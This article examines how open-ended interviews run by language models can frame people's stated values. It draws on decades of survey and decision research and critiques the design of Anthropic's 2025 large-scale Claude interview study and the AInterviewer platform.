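# Open-Ended Interviews by Language Models and the Framing of People's Values

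## Framing and open questions before language models

Value elicitation is any procedure for getting people to state what matters to them. Pollsters use questionnaires, anthropologists use long conversations, and economists ask how much people would pay for clean air or a quiet street. Since 2023, researchers and AI companies have also used language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the simplest arrangement, the model interviews a person by text, writes its own follow-up questions, and summarizes the answers. Some projects interview many people this way and combine the results into a value specification, a written statement of values or rules for guiding a decision or an AI system.

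The main argument for open-ended interviews is that they should reduce framing, the influence of a question's wording, options, order or context on the answer, apart from what the person thinks. A fixed questionnaire leaves a lot of room for framing because the researcher chooses every word before meeting any respondents. An interview should leave less, because respondents use their own words and the follow-ups depend on their answers. Critics reply that an interviewer who picks the follow-ups and writes the summary has many chances to influence the result, and that outsiders can inspect those choices less easily than a printed questionnaire. Both positions are older than language models. Survey researchers, therapists and psychologists of decision making had worked on them since the 1940s, and some of their experiments bear directly on what to expect from a model.

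### The basic terms

Researchers can study what people value in their work with a closed question, which respondents answer by choosing from a given list, or an open question, which they answer in their own words. In a well-known American closed question, the interviewer hands over a card and asks which item the person would most prefer in a job: a high income, no danger of being fired, short hours with plenty of free time, chances for advancement, or important work that brings a feeling of accomplishment. The open version is "What would you most prefer in a job?"

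Imagine a warehouse worker answers the open version with "I like it when they leave me alone to get on with it." Nothing on the card quite matches this. If she had seen the card, she might have picked accomplishment, short hours, or whichever option seemed closest that day.

A probe is a follow-up question to an answer. Researchers write a fixed probe in advance and ask it of everyone ("Why is that important to you?"). The interviewer words an adaptive probe after hearing or reading the answer, such as "Who doesn't leave you alone at the moment?" A leading question suggests its own answer or presupposes something the respondent has not said. "So independence matters more to you than pay?" is leading because the worker never mentioned pay. But the adaptive probe also presupposes that somebody is bothering her. It is hard to fit a question closely to an answer without reading something into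 the answer.

In a fully structured interview, the interviewer reads every question as printed. In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer follows an agenda, with the topics, main questions, order and instructions fixed beforehand, but can word the follow-up questions, called probes, during the conversation. A language model that has a list of topics and can ask follow-up questions is running a semi-structured interview.

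Psychologists who study decisions often use "framing" more narrowly, to mean describing the same options in different ways. Tversky and Kahneman (1980) studied such problems in *The Framing of Decisions and the Rationality of Choice*. The most famous concerns a disease expected to kill 600 people. In the version published in *Science* in 1981, 72 percent of one group preferred a programme that would save 200 people for certain to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When a second group read the same options described in terms of deaths, 78 percent took the gamble. The two descriptions were logically equivalent, so the gap cannot reflect people's views of the outcomes themselves. The two job questions are not equivalent in that sense, because the worker has to recognize what she wants among five items when she has the card and think of it unaided when she doesn't. A difference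 between the two sets of answers shows that the form of the question matters, but it does not by itself show which set to believe.

### Open and closed questions compared

The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser measured that difference in a 1979 survey experiment, in which some respondents got the job question with the card and others got the open wording. The main result, according to *Wiki surveys*, a section of Matthew Salganik's social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, was that nearly 60 percent of the open answers fell outside the five options the researchers had written.

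That figure measures how well one list covered people's answers. It is not the share of card respondents who gave a false answer, because someone who would have said "friendly colleagues" may also sincerely prefer a secure job to the other four items on the card. The figure also depends on coding, which means assigning passages or whole transcripts to categories so that they can be counted. Somebody had to read each open answer and decide whether, for example, "a job that means something" belonged with the fifth item on the card, and a generous coder would have found fewer answers outside the list than a strict one.

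Lists can also inflate an answer. In their 1981 book on question form, Schuman and Presser reported an experiment in which American adults said what was most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. When the question came with a list, 61.5 percent chose "to think for themselves", but only 4.6 percent gave an answer in that category when they used their own words. The question is about values in the ordinary sense, and depending on its form, a researcher could have reported independent thinking as the leading value of American adults or as a marginal one.

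The same thing happens with less abstract subjects. Pew Research Center's guidance on questionnaire design describes a poll taken after the 2008 presidential election about which issue mattered most to people's vote. Of those who heard a list of five issues, 58 percent chose the economy, compared with 35 percent of those who answered without a list. Only 8 percent of those who heard the list named something not on it, compared with 43 percent of those who answered freely. The list therefore drew people away from answers they would otherwise have given, even though they could have named other issues.

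On this evidence, the open question seems to frame answers less than the closed one. Schuman and Jacqueline Scott complicated this conclusion in a 1987 article in *Science*. They first showed how strongly a list can influence answers. When they asked an open question about the most important problem facing the country, only about 2 percent of respondents named the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalized abortion or pollution. They then gave other respondents a list of these four problems and told them they could name a different one. Sixty percent still chose from the list.

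Schuman and Scott's other experiment pointed to the opposite conclusion. It asked about the most important national or world event or change of the past fifty years. About 1 percent of those who answered in their own words mentioned the invention of the computer, but about 30 percent chose it from a list of five, making it the most popular item, ahead of the Second World War. The words "event" and "change" probably bring wars and assassinations to mind, and people do not think of a machine until somebody mentions it. It seems less likely that so many people chose the computer merely because it was listed. Even without a list, the wording of the open question limited the answers people considered. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011), an account of Schuman and Presser's book for questionnaire designers, likewise says that open questions are not as open as they seem.

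Research on decision making also supports this. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked people to write down their objectives for a decision that mattered to them, then showed them a longer list and asked them to mark the objectives that applied. Participants had left out nearly half of the objectives they then marked as relevant, and they rated the missed ones as almost as important as those they had thought of themselves. Some of this may be because a worthy objective is easy to tick when it appears on a list, but the importance ratings make it harder to explain the whole result that way. The warehouse worker's silence about pay is therefore weak evidence that she does not care about it.

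One old worry about open questions was that they mostly measure how articulate people are. The political scientist John Geer checked this with data from American election surveys in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?* (1988). He found that almost everyone answers open questions, and that the few who skip one seem uninterested in that particular question rather than unable to reply. In *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (1991), he ran an experiment to test whether open answers reflect respondents' important concerns, and concluded that on balance they do. This is compatible with the computer result, because what people say first can be important to them even if they leave other important things unsaid.

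According to Geer, closed questions came to dominate surveys because open answers are harder and more expensive to code and analyze. Methodologists therefore looked for compromises. One was to collect open answers from a small sample first and build the closed list from them. The first lesson Effortmark draws from Schuman and Presser is to "start with open questions and test a lot." Schuman had proposed another compromise in 1966, which was to keep the closed questions but follow some of them with open probes for a random sample of respondents, to find out what people had meant by their choices. A language model can probe every respondent and read every transcript at little cost, which changes the economics of both methods.

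Schuman and Presser (2006), in *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980*, present data from over 200 experiments in 34 surveys, and the comparison of open and closed questions is just one of the contrasts. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, review others, including the offer of a middle alternative, the order of the alternatives and the treatment of "don't know" answers. Such experiments show that different versions of a question give different results, but they cannot alone settle which version is best. To say that one version came closer to the truth, a researcher needs some idea of what the truth would be, and for values that is disputed.

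### Rogers and the non-directive interview

While survey researchers tried to write better questions, the psychologist Carl Rogers wanted to ask almost none. He had developed non-directive counselling, later known as client-centered therapy, in which the client decides what to talk about and the counsellor tries only to understand and to show that he has understood. In 1945 he argued in the *American Journal of Sociology* that the same method could be used in social research. He thought an interviewer who neither steered nor judged would learn private attitudes that people keep from an ordinary questioner, and would bias the record less.

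Rogers also used interviews outside the clinic. According to the Association for Psychological Science, he interviewed gunners returning from battle missions during the Second World War, and the material contributed to recommendations for helping them adjust to civilian life. His supervisor was Rensis Likert, after whom the Likert scale is named, on which people choose an answer from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

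Rogers (1946), in *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy*, allows the counsellor to reflect and clarify the attitudes that the client has expressed, and to accept them without approving or disapproving. He rules out questioning, probing, blame, interpretation, advice, suggestion, persuasion and reassurance. Under these rules, when the warehouse worker says that she likes to be left alone, the interviewer may answer, "You're happiest when nobody interferes." The interviewer may not ask who interferes, tell her that many people feel the same, or say that it must be frustrating to have a manager who hovers. The case for interviews by language models rests largely on adaptive probes, and Rogers would have counted every one of them as a departure from the method.

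Rogers (1947), in *Some Observations on the Organization of Personality*, compared the experience of non-directive therapy to that of a physician who can look directly into a patient's stomach and watch digestion. He saw the method as a way to observe a person's attitudes. The comparison assumes that those attitudes already exist, that they would operate the same way without an observer, and that a sufficiently discreet observer can see them as they are.

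This has two difficulties as a research method. First, the counsellor has to choose which part of an answer to reflect. A long answer may contain several feelings, and the client is likely to go on talking about the one the counsellor gives back. Rogers knew that this took judgment, and he later complained that people had reduced his approach to repeating the client's last words. But he left the selection to the interviewer's empathy, with no rule that a second person could check, and researchers who later went through recordings found that even non-directive therapists reward some answers more than others. Second, the answers are hard to compare. If every respondent picks the topics, a researcher who wants to know how many people care about job security can only count those who happened to bring it up, and the experiments on open questions show how much that depends on what was on people's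 minds at the time.

### Held and constructed values

Rogers's physician and the critics of the closed list both assume that people have the value beforehand and that a bad method distorts it. In 1980 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein questioned this assumption in a chapter on "labile" values, meaning values that shift easily. In its later reprint, *Knowing What You Want* (1988), they call it an article of faith that people have reasonably well-defined opinions about how desirable things are, and that careful questioning can bring these out through neutral procedures. When people do not know what they want, the psychologists write, the procedure may shape the values they express, and "the method becomes the message." It can add random error by confusing people, push everyone the same way by hinting at a correct response, or make opinions look clearer and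 more extreme than they are.

On the held view of value elicitation, a person has a value before anyone asks about it, and framing is anything that makes the answer differ from that value. On the constructed view, the person works out at least part of the value while answering, using what the question and the situation provide. No wording is neutral on this view, because there is no answer to distort until the question is worded in some way.

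The clearest evidence for construction comes from gambling. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviewed two decades of it in 1995. In a study that he and Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, people considered pairs of bets such as these:

- The P bet gives an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24.
- The $ bet gives a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5.

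Each chip was worth 25 cents, and both bets had an expected value of 9 chips. Participants first chose which bet they would rather play, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but priced the $ bet higher about 88 percent of the time. Even among those who had chosen the P bet, 87 percent priced the $ bet higher.

Write H for the bet with the high probability of winning, L for the bet with the low probability and the large prize, and C for the selling price of each. A preference reversal is then the combination

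H ≻ L and C(L) > C(H),

where "≻" means "preferred to". It conflicts with procedure invariance, the principle that a person's order of preference should not depend on the method used to elicit it, unless the person's preferences run in a circle. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman designed an experiment in 1990 to tell the two explanations apart. People reversed their preferences at the usual rate of 40 to 50 percent. Only 10 percent of the reversals came from circular preferences, and the other 90 percent violated procedure invariance, mostly because people overpriced the bet with the large prize.

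Slovic favours compatibility as the explanation. People answering in dollars give extra weight to amounts already in dollars, so the size of the prize counts for more when they set a price than when they choose. When the researchers replaced money prizes with ones such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent. Reversals also occur without risk. Offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74 percent of people chose the earlier payment, but 75 percent priced the later one higher.

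The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit the finding. They listed thirteen criticisms and possible artifacts, including the chance that people behave oddly around psychologists. They used real incentives, allowed participants to express indifference and had economists run the sessions, and the reversals persisted. The reversals disappeared only in later experiments, in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Those later results offer some support to defenders of held values, since they suggest that people can arrive at stable preferences with enough practice, but an interview about what matters in life usually offers none of those conditions.

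It would be a mistake to read too much into gambles for chips, because few people come to a casino with a considered view on a 2/12 chance of winning 79 of them. The warehouse worker has had years to find out what she likes and dislikes about her job. Fischhoff (1991) observed that researchers in different disciplines make different assumptions about how much of a view people already have before they are asked, so some risk reading too much into people's answers and others too little. A middle position is more plausible than either extreme. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, hold that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation and have to construct specific preferences from more basic values. The worker may be quite certain that she wants to be treated as a competent adult, but have no view on whether she would give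 up a tenth of her wages for it until someone asks.

In *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods*, Fischhoff (2006) identifies four elements in answering a question. Someone specifies the question, and the respondent interprets its terms, works out a value for that question from her more general values, and expresses it in a public form. Framing can enter at any of these points. For example, the researcher decides to ask about wages, and the worker wonders whether "left alone" includes breaks, remembers last week's quarrel with a supervisor as she works out her answer, and has to turn that answer into a number, a tick or a paragraph.

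The meaning of "less framed" depends on which view is right. On the held view, it means more accurate. Before the interview, the worker already wanted to be left alone, and the better method produces answers closer to that. Removing the card should help, as should keeping the interviewer's opinions out of the interview. Good methods should also agree, so when an open and a closed question give different results, at least one result is wrong.

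On the constructed view, a person may have no earlier answer to be close to, so "less framed" has to mean something else. It could mean that the answer is stable, meaning that another interviewer using other words would have arrived at much the same statement. It could mean that the relevant considerations came up before she settled on the answer, whoever raised them. By that standard a list can make an answer less framed, as the example of the invention of the computer suggests. Or it could mean that she can see how the interviewer influenced her and still endorses the result. These standards can conflict. An interviewer who nudges everybody towards independence in the same way will get very stable answers, and a person may happily endorse a summary that flatters her. Anyone who claims that an interview is less framed than a questionnaire therefore has to say which sense they mean, because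 evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The constructed view is compatible with interviewing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein thought that, for learning what a person really feels about an issue, there may be no substitute for an interactive procedure that acknowledges the elicitor's part in helping her create and express her values. They added that even the greatest care might not remove fundamental inconsistencies. Later researchers built similar methods for environmental policy, where surveys usually ask what people would pay to protect a river or a species. In *Valuing Environmental Resources* (1993), Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that such questions make unrealistic cognitive demands, and propose a procedure based on decision analysis that helps respondents structure their values. Theresa Satterfield found in 2001 that narrative tasks helped people voice a broader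 range of environmental values. Rogers wanted interviewers not to influence the content of what people said, whereas these researchers accept that interviewers will and try to make that influence useful. Experiments on AI interviewers have since begun to test whether the influence outlasts the conversation.

### The stages of a model-run interview

An interview by a language model passes through five stages between the researcher's plan and the published finding. At each stage, a person's choices or a model's output can affect what the respondent appears to value.

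The researcher sets the agenda before the worker types anything, by choosing the subject (jobs), the opening question (what the worker would most prefer), and the model's instructions (for instance, to be warm and ask for concrete examples). Schuman and Scott's experiments concern this stage, because the opening question determines where people look for an answer.

After a respondent says "I like it when they leave me alone to get on with it", the model could ask about her supervisor, what she is proud of, or whether she prefers working by herself. Each question leads to a different transcript, and respondents who gave the same first answer may get different follow-up questions.

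The model will usually also paraphrase answers during the interview, often just before the next question. For example, "It sounds like autonomy is really important to you" replaces the worker's complaint about interruptions with an abstract noun, and is also slightly approving. If she says yes, "autonomy" is recorded as her own word.

After the interviews, a person or a model codes each transcript by assigning it to a category such as "autonomy", "working conditions" or "relations with management". The categories may be chosen beforehand or drawn from the transcripts. Coding can reintroduce the closed list that the interview was meant to avoid, but the respondent never sees this list.

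The last stage is aggregation, which combines many people's coded answers or summaries into one result. The result may be a percentage, such as the share of warehouse workers who put autonomy first, or a value specification. In either case, someone has to decide how to weigh a person who spoke at length about one value against a person who briefly mentioned six, and what to do with a value that only a few people brought up.

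## What is decided before the first answer

The researcher settles more than the agenda before the respondent starts typing. The stated purpose, the sponsor's name, the length of the interview and the choice of whom to invite can also affect the answers. Respondents see only some of these decisions.

In December 2025, Anthropic invited users of its chatbot, Claude, to be interviewed by a version of Claude instructed for the task. Over one week, 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, the interviewer asked everyone a set list of questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers. Anthropic believes this is the largest and most multilingual qualitative study ever conducted. Several participants posted their transcripts online, so readers can check Anthropic's account of the questions against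 them.

### Instructions the respondent does not see

Anthropic had first tried out the tool, called Anthropic Interviewer, on 1,250 professionals. In the post that introduced it, Anthropic (2025) describes three phases:

- In planning, researchers write a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions for the model. The model drafts the questions and a planned flow of conversation, and the researchers edit them.
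- In interviewing, the model follows this plan in a live conversation, with another system prompt on good interviewing practice.
- In analysis, a researcher and the model go through the transcripts together. The model starts from the interview plan and produces answers to the research questions with illustrative quotations, while a separate AI tool finds and counts themes.

The model uses the plan both to ask the questions and to interpret the answers, so an emphasis in the plan can affect the result twice. A later summary by Anthropic also describes the tool as analyzing responses against the original research plan.

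The planning instructions for interviewing the 1,250 professionals included the researchers' hypotheses about each group, and the model also had the research goals. The goal for the 125 scientists mentioned "trust levels, and barriers to adoption", while the goals for creative professionals and the general workforce mentioned neither. Anthropic then found that trust and reliability were the main barrier in 79 percent of the interviews with scientists. Scientists may well be more wary of AI than other people, but no comparable group of scientists was interviewed without that goal, so the figure doesn't separate concerns they would have raised themselves from those the model had reason to ask about. Anthropic released these transcripts with the participants' consent, so anyone can check whether the scientist or the model brought up trust first.

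The December conversations were also more scripted than the word "adaptive" might suggest. In three transcripts that participants posted, *anthropic research subject #80,508*, *Interview with Claude* (2025) and *what the ai*, the greeting is identical and the same main questions come in the same order, with small changes in wording. An excerpt from a fourth, *My interview with the Claude AI Interviewer*, begins the same way. Near the end of each of the three full transcripts, the model uses the same words to say that it would like to go back to something the person mentioned earlier, although the topic differs.

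Fixing parts of an interview in advance can be useful because it makes interviews easier to compare. Some researchers also fix the type of follow-up. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, everyone gets an open question about the most important problem facing the country, but one group gets no probes, another gets probes that ask them to confirm a category, and another gets probes about elaboration or relevance. Comparing these groups can show how the probes affect answers. Anthropic's study gave everyone essentially the same agenda, so it has no such groups to compare.

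### What the questions invite and leave out

In the transcripts, the agenda runs as follows:

1. The last thing the person used an AI chatbot for
2. What the person would wish for from AI, and the hope behind the wish
3. An experience with AI that felt like a step toward that vision
4. Developments in AI that would go against the vision or the person's values
5. A return to something the person said earlier
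6. Anything else the person wants to add

Anthropic's report gives the wish question as "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" In the transcripts, the model asks what people would choose if AI could help them with anything in their lives. Both versions invite people to ignore cost, feasibility and side effects, which makes sense if the aim is to learn what they want rather than which software feature they would like next. But both also make AI the means and the respondent the beneficiary. A warehouse worker whose main wish is that her employer not use AI to time her breaks has no natural answer, because she doesn't want AI to do anything for her.

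People can depart from the question. Interviewees were asked about themselves, but in 9.4 percent of interviews the main hope was a change in society, such as curing disease or reducing poverty. That share would probably have been higher if they had been asked what AI should do for the world.

The opening question may also influence the answers, because it asks about a recent use of a chatbot, which for many people is a work task. The largest group of participants, about 19 percent, wanted AI to help them do better work. Anthropic finds this unsurprising because people use AI heavily for work. That is probably part of the explanation, but the interview had also just reminded many of them of work. Schuman and Scott's experiment on important events showed how much an open question can limit the answers that come to mind.

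After people stated their wish, the model asked about the hope behind it. Anthropic writes that many people who started with productivity then turned to other priorities, and a wish to automate e-mail became a wish for more time with family. In two of the transcripts the model asks about "the larger hope", and in the third it asks what the help would "free you up to actually do". These questions are reasonable, but they presuppose that the wish is a means to something bigger. Someone who just likes getting through e-mail quickly has to think of a larger purpose or admit they don't have one.

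The next question differs more from its published wording. According to the report, 81 percent of people answered yes when asked whether AI had ever taken a step toward their vision. In all three full transcripts, the model instead asks the person to describe a time when working with AI felt like such a step. This is a leading question because it presupposes that such a time existed. A participant with no such experience had to correct the interviewer, though 19 percent of the answers were still placed in the category for AI that had not delivered. The difference may be small for regular users of Claude, but if the other interviews used the same wording, the 81 percent does not measure what a plain yes-or-no question would have measured.

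The report words the concerns question as whether AI could develop in ways "that would be contrary to your vision or what you value". The transcripts have "developed or deployed", which makes it easier to mention how employers and governments use existing systems. In both versions, the interviewer asks for a conflict with something the person values. The interviewer does not ask how likely that conflict is, how much it worries the person, or which downsides would be acceptable.

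Later accounts simplified the question. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* gives it as "what scares you?", and Anthropic's own heading for the results is "What people worry about". Both differ from the original question. People can name a development that would go against their values without fearing it, and they can fear something that did not come to mind as the opposite of a wish about their schedule. The 6.7 percent who brought up existential risk are therefore not the only participants who worry about it.

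The three transcripts suggest what the concerns question missed. When asked at the end whether they had anything to add, one person described a chatbot that had made a bad period worse, another warned that chatbots are too flattering, and the third asked the company to consider a single mother whose data-entry job it might think redundant. All three still had something important to say after the main question about concerns, though three interviews whose participants chose to publish them are not enough to show how common this was.

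### Hopes before concerns

The study's central claim, which Anthropic calls "light and shade", is that people who value a particular benefit of AI also tend to fear the corresponding harm. Anthropic acknowledges that the order of the questions may have led people to dwell on such tensions, because a question about a positive vision came first, followed by one about concerns that would counter it. This order may also have led people to dwell on the positive side. In the transcripts, the model's message that the interview is about halfway through comes before any question about concerns, and is followed by a request for a good experience.

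People may also have put less effort into later answers, as Anthropic notes. Hybrid Horizons' *What do you want from AI?*, a commentary that cites the study's appendix, reports that 97.6 percent of answers to the vision question were substantive, compared with 88.1 percent for the concerns question. The drop could mean that people were tired or that they had fewer concerns than hopes. Everyone got the questions in the same order, so the figures cannot show which explanation is correct.

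Anthropic replies that the structure of the interview cannot explain everything. If it were driving the co-occurrence of hopes and fears, the company argues, the effect should be roughly uniform across the five tensions it measured, but it ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 times. Write H for the share of people who mention a benefit, F for the share who mention the matching harm, and B for the share who mention both. The multiple is then

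B / (H × F),

which equals 1 when the benefit and the harm are unrelated. Anthropic found that 16 percent mentioned emotional support and 12 percent mentioned emotional dependence, so about 1.9 percent would have mentioned both by chance. Since 22 percent mentioned at least one, about 6 percent must have mentioned both, which is three times as many.

The trouble with this argument is that the multiple depends on how common a topic is. Half of all participants mentioned saving time, so people who worried about illusory productivity could be at most twice as likely as the average participant to mention it. That pair could not have reached 3.0 whatever people thought. Nor would a uniform effect of order produce uniform multiples. Suppose hopes and fears were otherwise unrelated, and the order of the questions added 4 percentage points to the share mentioning both sides of every topic. Anthropic's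 published shares would then give these results:

| Benefit and harm | Mention benefit | Mention harm | Both by chance | Multiple after adding 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning and cognitive atrophy | 33% | 17% | 5.6% | 1.7 |
| Better decisions and unreliability | 22% | 37% | 8.1% | 1.5 |
| Emotional support and dependence | 16% | 12% | 1.9% | 3.1 |
| Time-saving and illusory productivity | 50% | 18% | 9.0% | 1.4 |
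| Economic empowerment and displacement | 28% | 18% | 5.0% | 1.8 |

The 4-point figure is arbitrary, but applying the same push to every topic gives multiples from 1.4 to 3.1, about as wide a range as Anthropic reports, so the range alone is weak evidence against an effect of order. The correlations support Anthropic's case better. The economic pair had the weakest correlation, at 0.16 compared with an average of 0.25, whereas a uniform push would have made it the second strongest in the table, so something about the topic itself seems to matter.

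But even a real difference between topics does not show that order had no effect, because order can affect some topics more than others. A person who has just described confiding in a chatbot has an obvious answer when next asked what would go against that hope. Someone who hopes to start a business may have to think longer. Talkativeness could also contribute, since people who say more have more chances to mention both sides. The uneven effects suggest that order is not the only cause, but they don't show how much it contributes.

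Anthropic also makes a better argument, based on people's answers. Those who were excited about emotional support worried more about becoming dependent on it than about not getting it. Taken literally, the question about developments contrary to their vision is about not getting the support, so its wording does not easily explain the greater worry about dependence. To measure the effect of question order, Anthropic would have had to ask a random group of participants about their concerns first. With over 80,000 interviews, even a tenth of the sample would have been enough for a precise comparison.

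### Who got the invitation

Participation was voluntary, and the invitation was a pop-up inside Claude titled "Your vision for the future of AI", which was more likely to attract people who already had such a vision. Anthropic wrote in its report that it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account, but its December FAQ limited the study to Free, Pro and Max subscribers who had signed up at least two weeks earlier. According to Anthropic's privacy notice, the tool was also not available in commercial products such as Claude for Work, so the study left out people who used Claude only through an employer's account. It also left out people who had stopped using Claude or had never tried it.

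Participants were also spread unevenly across the 159 countries. About 23,000 were in North America and 15,000 in Western Europe, together nearly half the sample, and about 2,000 were in Sub-Saharan Africa. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected a sentence saying that 67 percent of people globally view AI positively, so that it referred to interviewees.

A separate survey gives some idea of how much the choice of participants can matter. In November and December 2025, YouGov polled 51,993 Americans for Anthropic (2026), weighting the results to match the US population aged 16 and over. Sixty-four percent were worried about AI causing job loss, whereas only about 25 percent of the North American interview participants raised jobs or the economy. The two studies also measured concern differently, so the gap may not be due to the enthusiasm of Claude users. The survey gave people a list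 of 20 harms and counted anyone who was at least somewhat worried about an item, while interview participants had to think of the issue themselves. Schuman and Presser's experiments showed that a list can make a large difference even when the people are alike.

It is safer to compare people within the survey, where everyone answered the same question. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54 percent worried about job loss, compared with 70 percent of those who did not use AI at all. Forty-six percent of daily users at work worried about cognitive dependency, the fear that people will become unable to think for themselves, compared with 62 percent of those who never used AI at work. Experience with AI may reassure people, or people who are already relaxed about it may use it more. Either way, a study that reaches only users will record only their views.

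### A company asking about its own product

A sponsor effect is a difference in answers that comes from who respondents think is asking. The sponsor here, Anthropic, had an unusual number of roles. It built the interviewer, wrote its instructions, recruited its own customers and makes one of the products they were discussing. The greeting introduced the model as an AI interviewer from Anthropic and promised that the answers would help shape how the company thinks about AI in everyday life. The closing message said the company would use the findings to build Claude. Some participants treated the interviewer and the product as the same thing. A South Korean respondent, explaining how a friendship had ended, said they had talked more "with you" at the time, and Anthropic added in brackets that this meant Claude.

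In its earlier post, Anthropic listed "demand characteristics" among the limitations of the test with professionals. These are cues that lead participants to behave as they think the researchers expect. The participants knew that an AI system was interviewing them about their use of AI, and the company noted that this could have affected their willingness to take part or their answers. The same applies to the December study, with the further limitation that its participants were customers.

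It is not obvious which way the effect is likely to go. People may be polite about a product when they seem to be talking to it. They may also ask for improvements, especially when the company has said it will act on the results. The most common concern was unreliability, at 26.7 percent, and 11.7 percent complained that AI is too restricted. Both are sincere worries for many people, but they are also what a customer would tell a manufacturer. A reader who had run similar studies inside other products commented under the Hybrid Horizons article that a promise to let feedback guide the future is enough to draw very personal answers, even without a conversational AI.

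In the survey, only 15 percent of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. The heaviest users of AI were more trusting than the public, so an interview under Anthropic's name may affect skeptics and enthusiasts differently. To measure this, researchers would have to randomly assign participants to the same interview under either Anthropic's name or another sponsor's, such as a university's.

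For some participants, the interviewer may also have had information about them before they typed anything. The privacy notice says the model could use information from previous conversations during the interview if the participant had switched on Claude's Memory feature. In *Interview with Claude*, the model mentions the participant's work with n8n, a program for automating tasks, although the participant never names it in the published conversation. The model may have drawn on Memory or guessed, and a researcher could not tell which from the transcript.

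## How the model chooses its follow-up questions

Like Rogers's counsellor, a model that interviews people has to choose which part of an answer to follow up. Suppose the warehouse worker had said more about what she would most prefer in a job: "I like it when they leave me alone to get on with it. The money isn't great, but on the early shift I can pick up my kids." The model could ask about her supervisors, her pay, her hours or her children.

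### One turn, step by step

The model receives the researcher's instructions and the transcript so far, then writes the next message. That message determines which part of the answer to pursue, what kind of probe to use, how to word it, and whether to stay on the subject or move to the next agenda item. In the simplest systems, one model makes all these choices at once by writing the message.

Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, studied interviews about what people want from software. Their basic prompt gave GPT-4o the interview's subject and the recent conversation, and asked for a follow-up question without any explanation. Readers of the resulting transcript see the question the model wrote, but not the others it could have written.

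They also left the model at its default setting for randomness, so the same prompt can produce a different question each time. Some of this variation will cancel out over thousands of interviews, but a steady preference for one kind of remark will remain because it pushes every interview in the same direction.

Human interviewers mostly base their follow-up questions on what they have just heard. Shen and colleagues collected fourteen interviews by trained interviewers about finding an apartment, a restaurant, a hiking trail or a clinic. Of the 146 follow-up questions, 71 made sense without any earlier context and another 33 needed only the turn before. Only two needed more than four earlier turns. A model has the whole transcript in its input, which makes it easier to return to an early remark, as Anthropic's interviewer did near the end of the published conversations.

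### Six kinds of probe

The table below shows six probes that could follow the worker's first sentence, "I like it when they leave me alone to get on with it."

| Kind of probe | Example | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Elaborate | "Could you tell me more about that?" | She has more to say |
| Specify | "When did you last have a shift like that?" | There has been such a shift, and one shift is a good guide to what she likes |
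| Clarify | "Who do you mean by 'they'?" | She has particular people in mind, and it matters who they are |
| Ask why | "Why is that important to you?" | It is important (she only said she liked it), and she knows the reason |
| Confirm an interpretation | "So what you value is independence?" | "Independence" is a fair name for what she described |
| Pose a hypothetical | "Would you take a better-paid job with a supervisor watching you?" | Pay and being left alone are things she would trade against each other |

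Asking the worker to "tell me more about that" assumes the least, partly because she decides what "that" refers to. The other probes leave her less choice, but they get answers that this request might not. For example, a researcher who never asks who "they" are may never find out whether the trouble is a manager or a chatty colleague.

Researchers classify probes differently. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* uses three kinds: confirmation, elaboration, and relevance probes, the last of which ask people to clarify an unclear or off-topic answer. Shen and colleagues sorted their interviewers' questions into seven kinds, including questions that change the subject, ask what else there is, or suggest a possible preference and ask for a yes or no. The kinds overlap in practice. "Who do you mean by 'they'?" asks a worker to clarify a word, but she may hear it as an invitation to complain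 about her boss.

### AInterviewer: probes modelled on the researcher's examples

Some systems split the interviewer's turn into separate steps, which makes it easier to see where a choice came from. *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source platform on which a researcher writes an interview guide with thematic sections, main questions, example probes and background notes. One of the note fields, called "framing", holds a sentence such as "This interview is about how people use generative AI", which stays in the model's input for the whole interview.

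The platform then runs each part of the interview as follows:

1. A classifier, here a language model that answers only yes or no, checks whether the person has already dealt with the next main question.
2. The system asks the question exactly as the researcher wrote it or, if the researcher allows it, has another model reword it to fit the conversation.
3. After the answer, a probing agent (a model with its own instructions) writes a follow-up from the transcript, the notes and the example probes.
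4. Further classifiers check before each probe whether the person has refused to answer, and after each probe whether there have been enough.

AInterviewer's design favours comparability, so everyone can get the same main questions in the same order. The model has freedom mainly in the probes and no score to maximize, so the researcher's examples are an important source of steering. If the examples under the job question are "How does your manager treat you?" and "Do you feel trusted at work?", the model has two examples of asking about supervision and none of asking about the school run. It can write a different probe, but the examples make supervision the obvious subject.

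The guide also affects when the model stops asking follow-up questions. A classifier checks whether there have been enough, using the conversation since the last main question and the researcher's description of that question and its section. If the researcher describes the question as being about working conditions, a few sentences on supervision may be enough to end the follow-ups, even if the worker was about to explain how much the early shift matters to her.

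The advantage of this design is that other people can inspect it. Researchers can share the guide and every agent's prompt, and randomly assign respondents to different versions of an interview. For example, they could interview half the respondents using a guide with example probes about supervision and the other half using a guide with example probes about pay, then see how much the transcripts differ.

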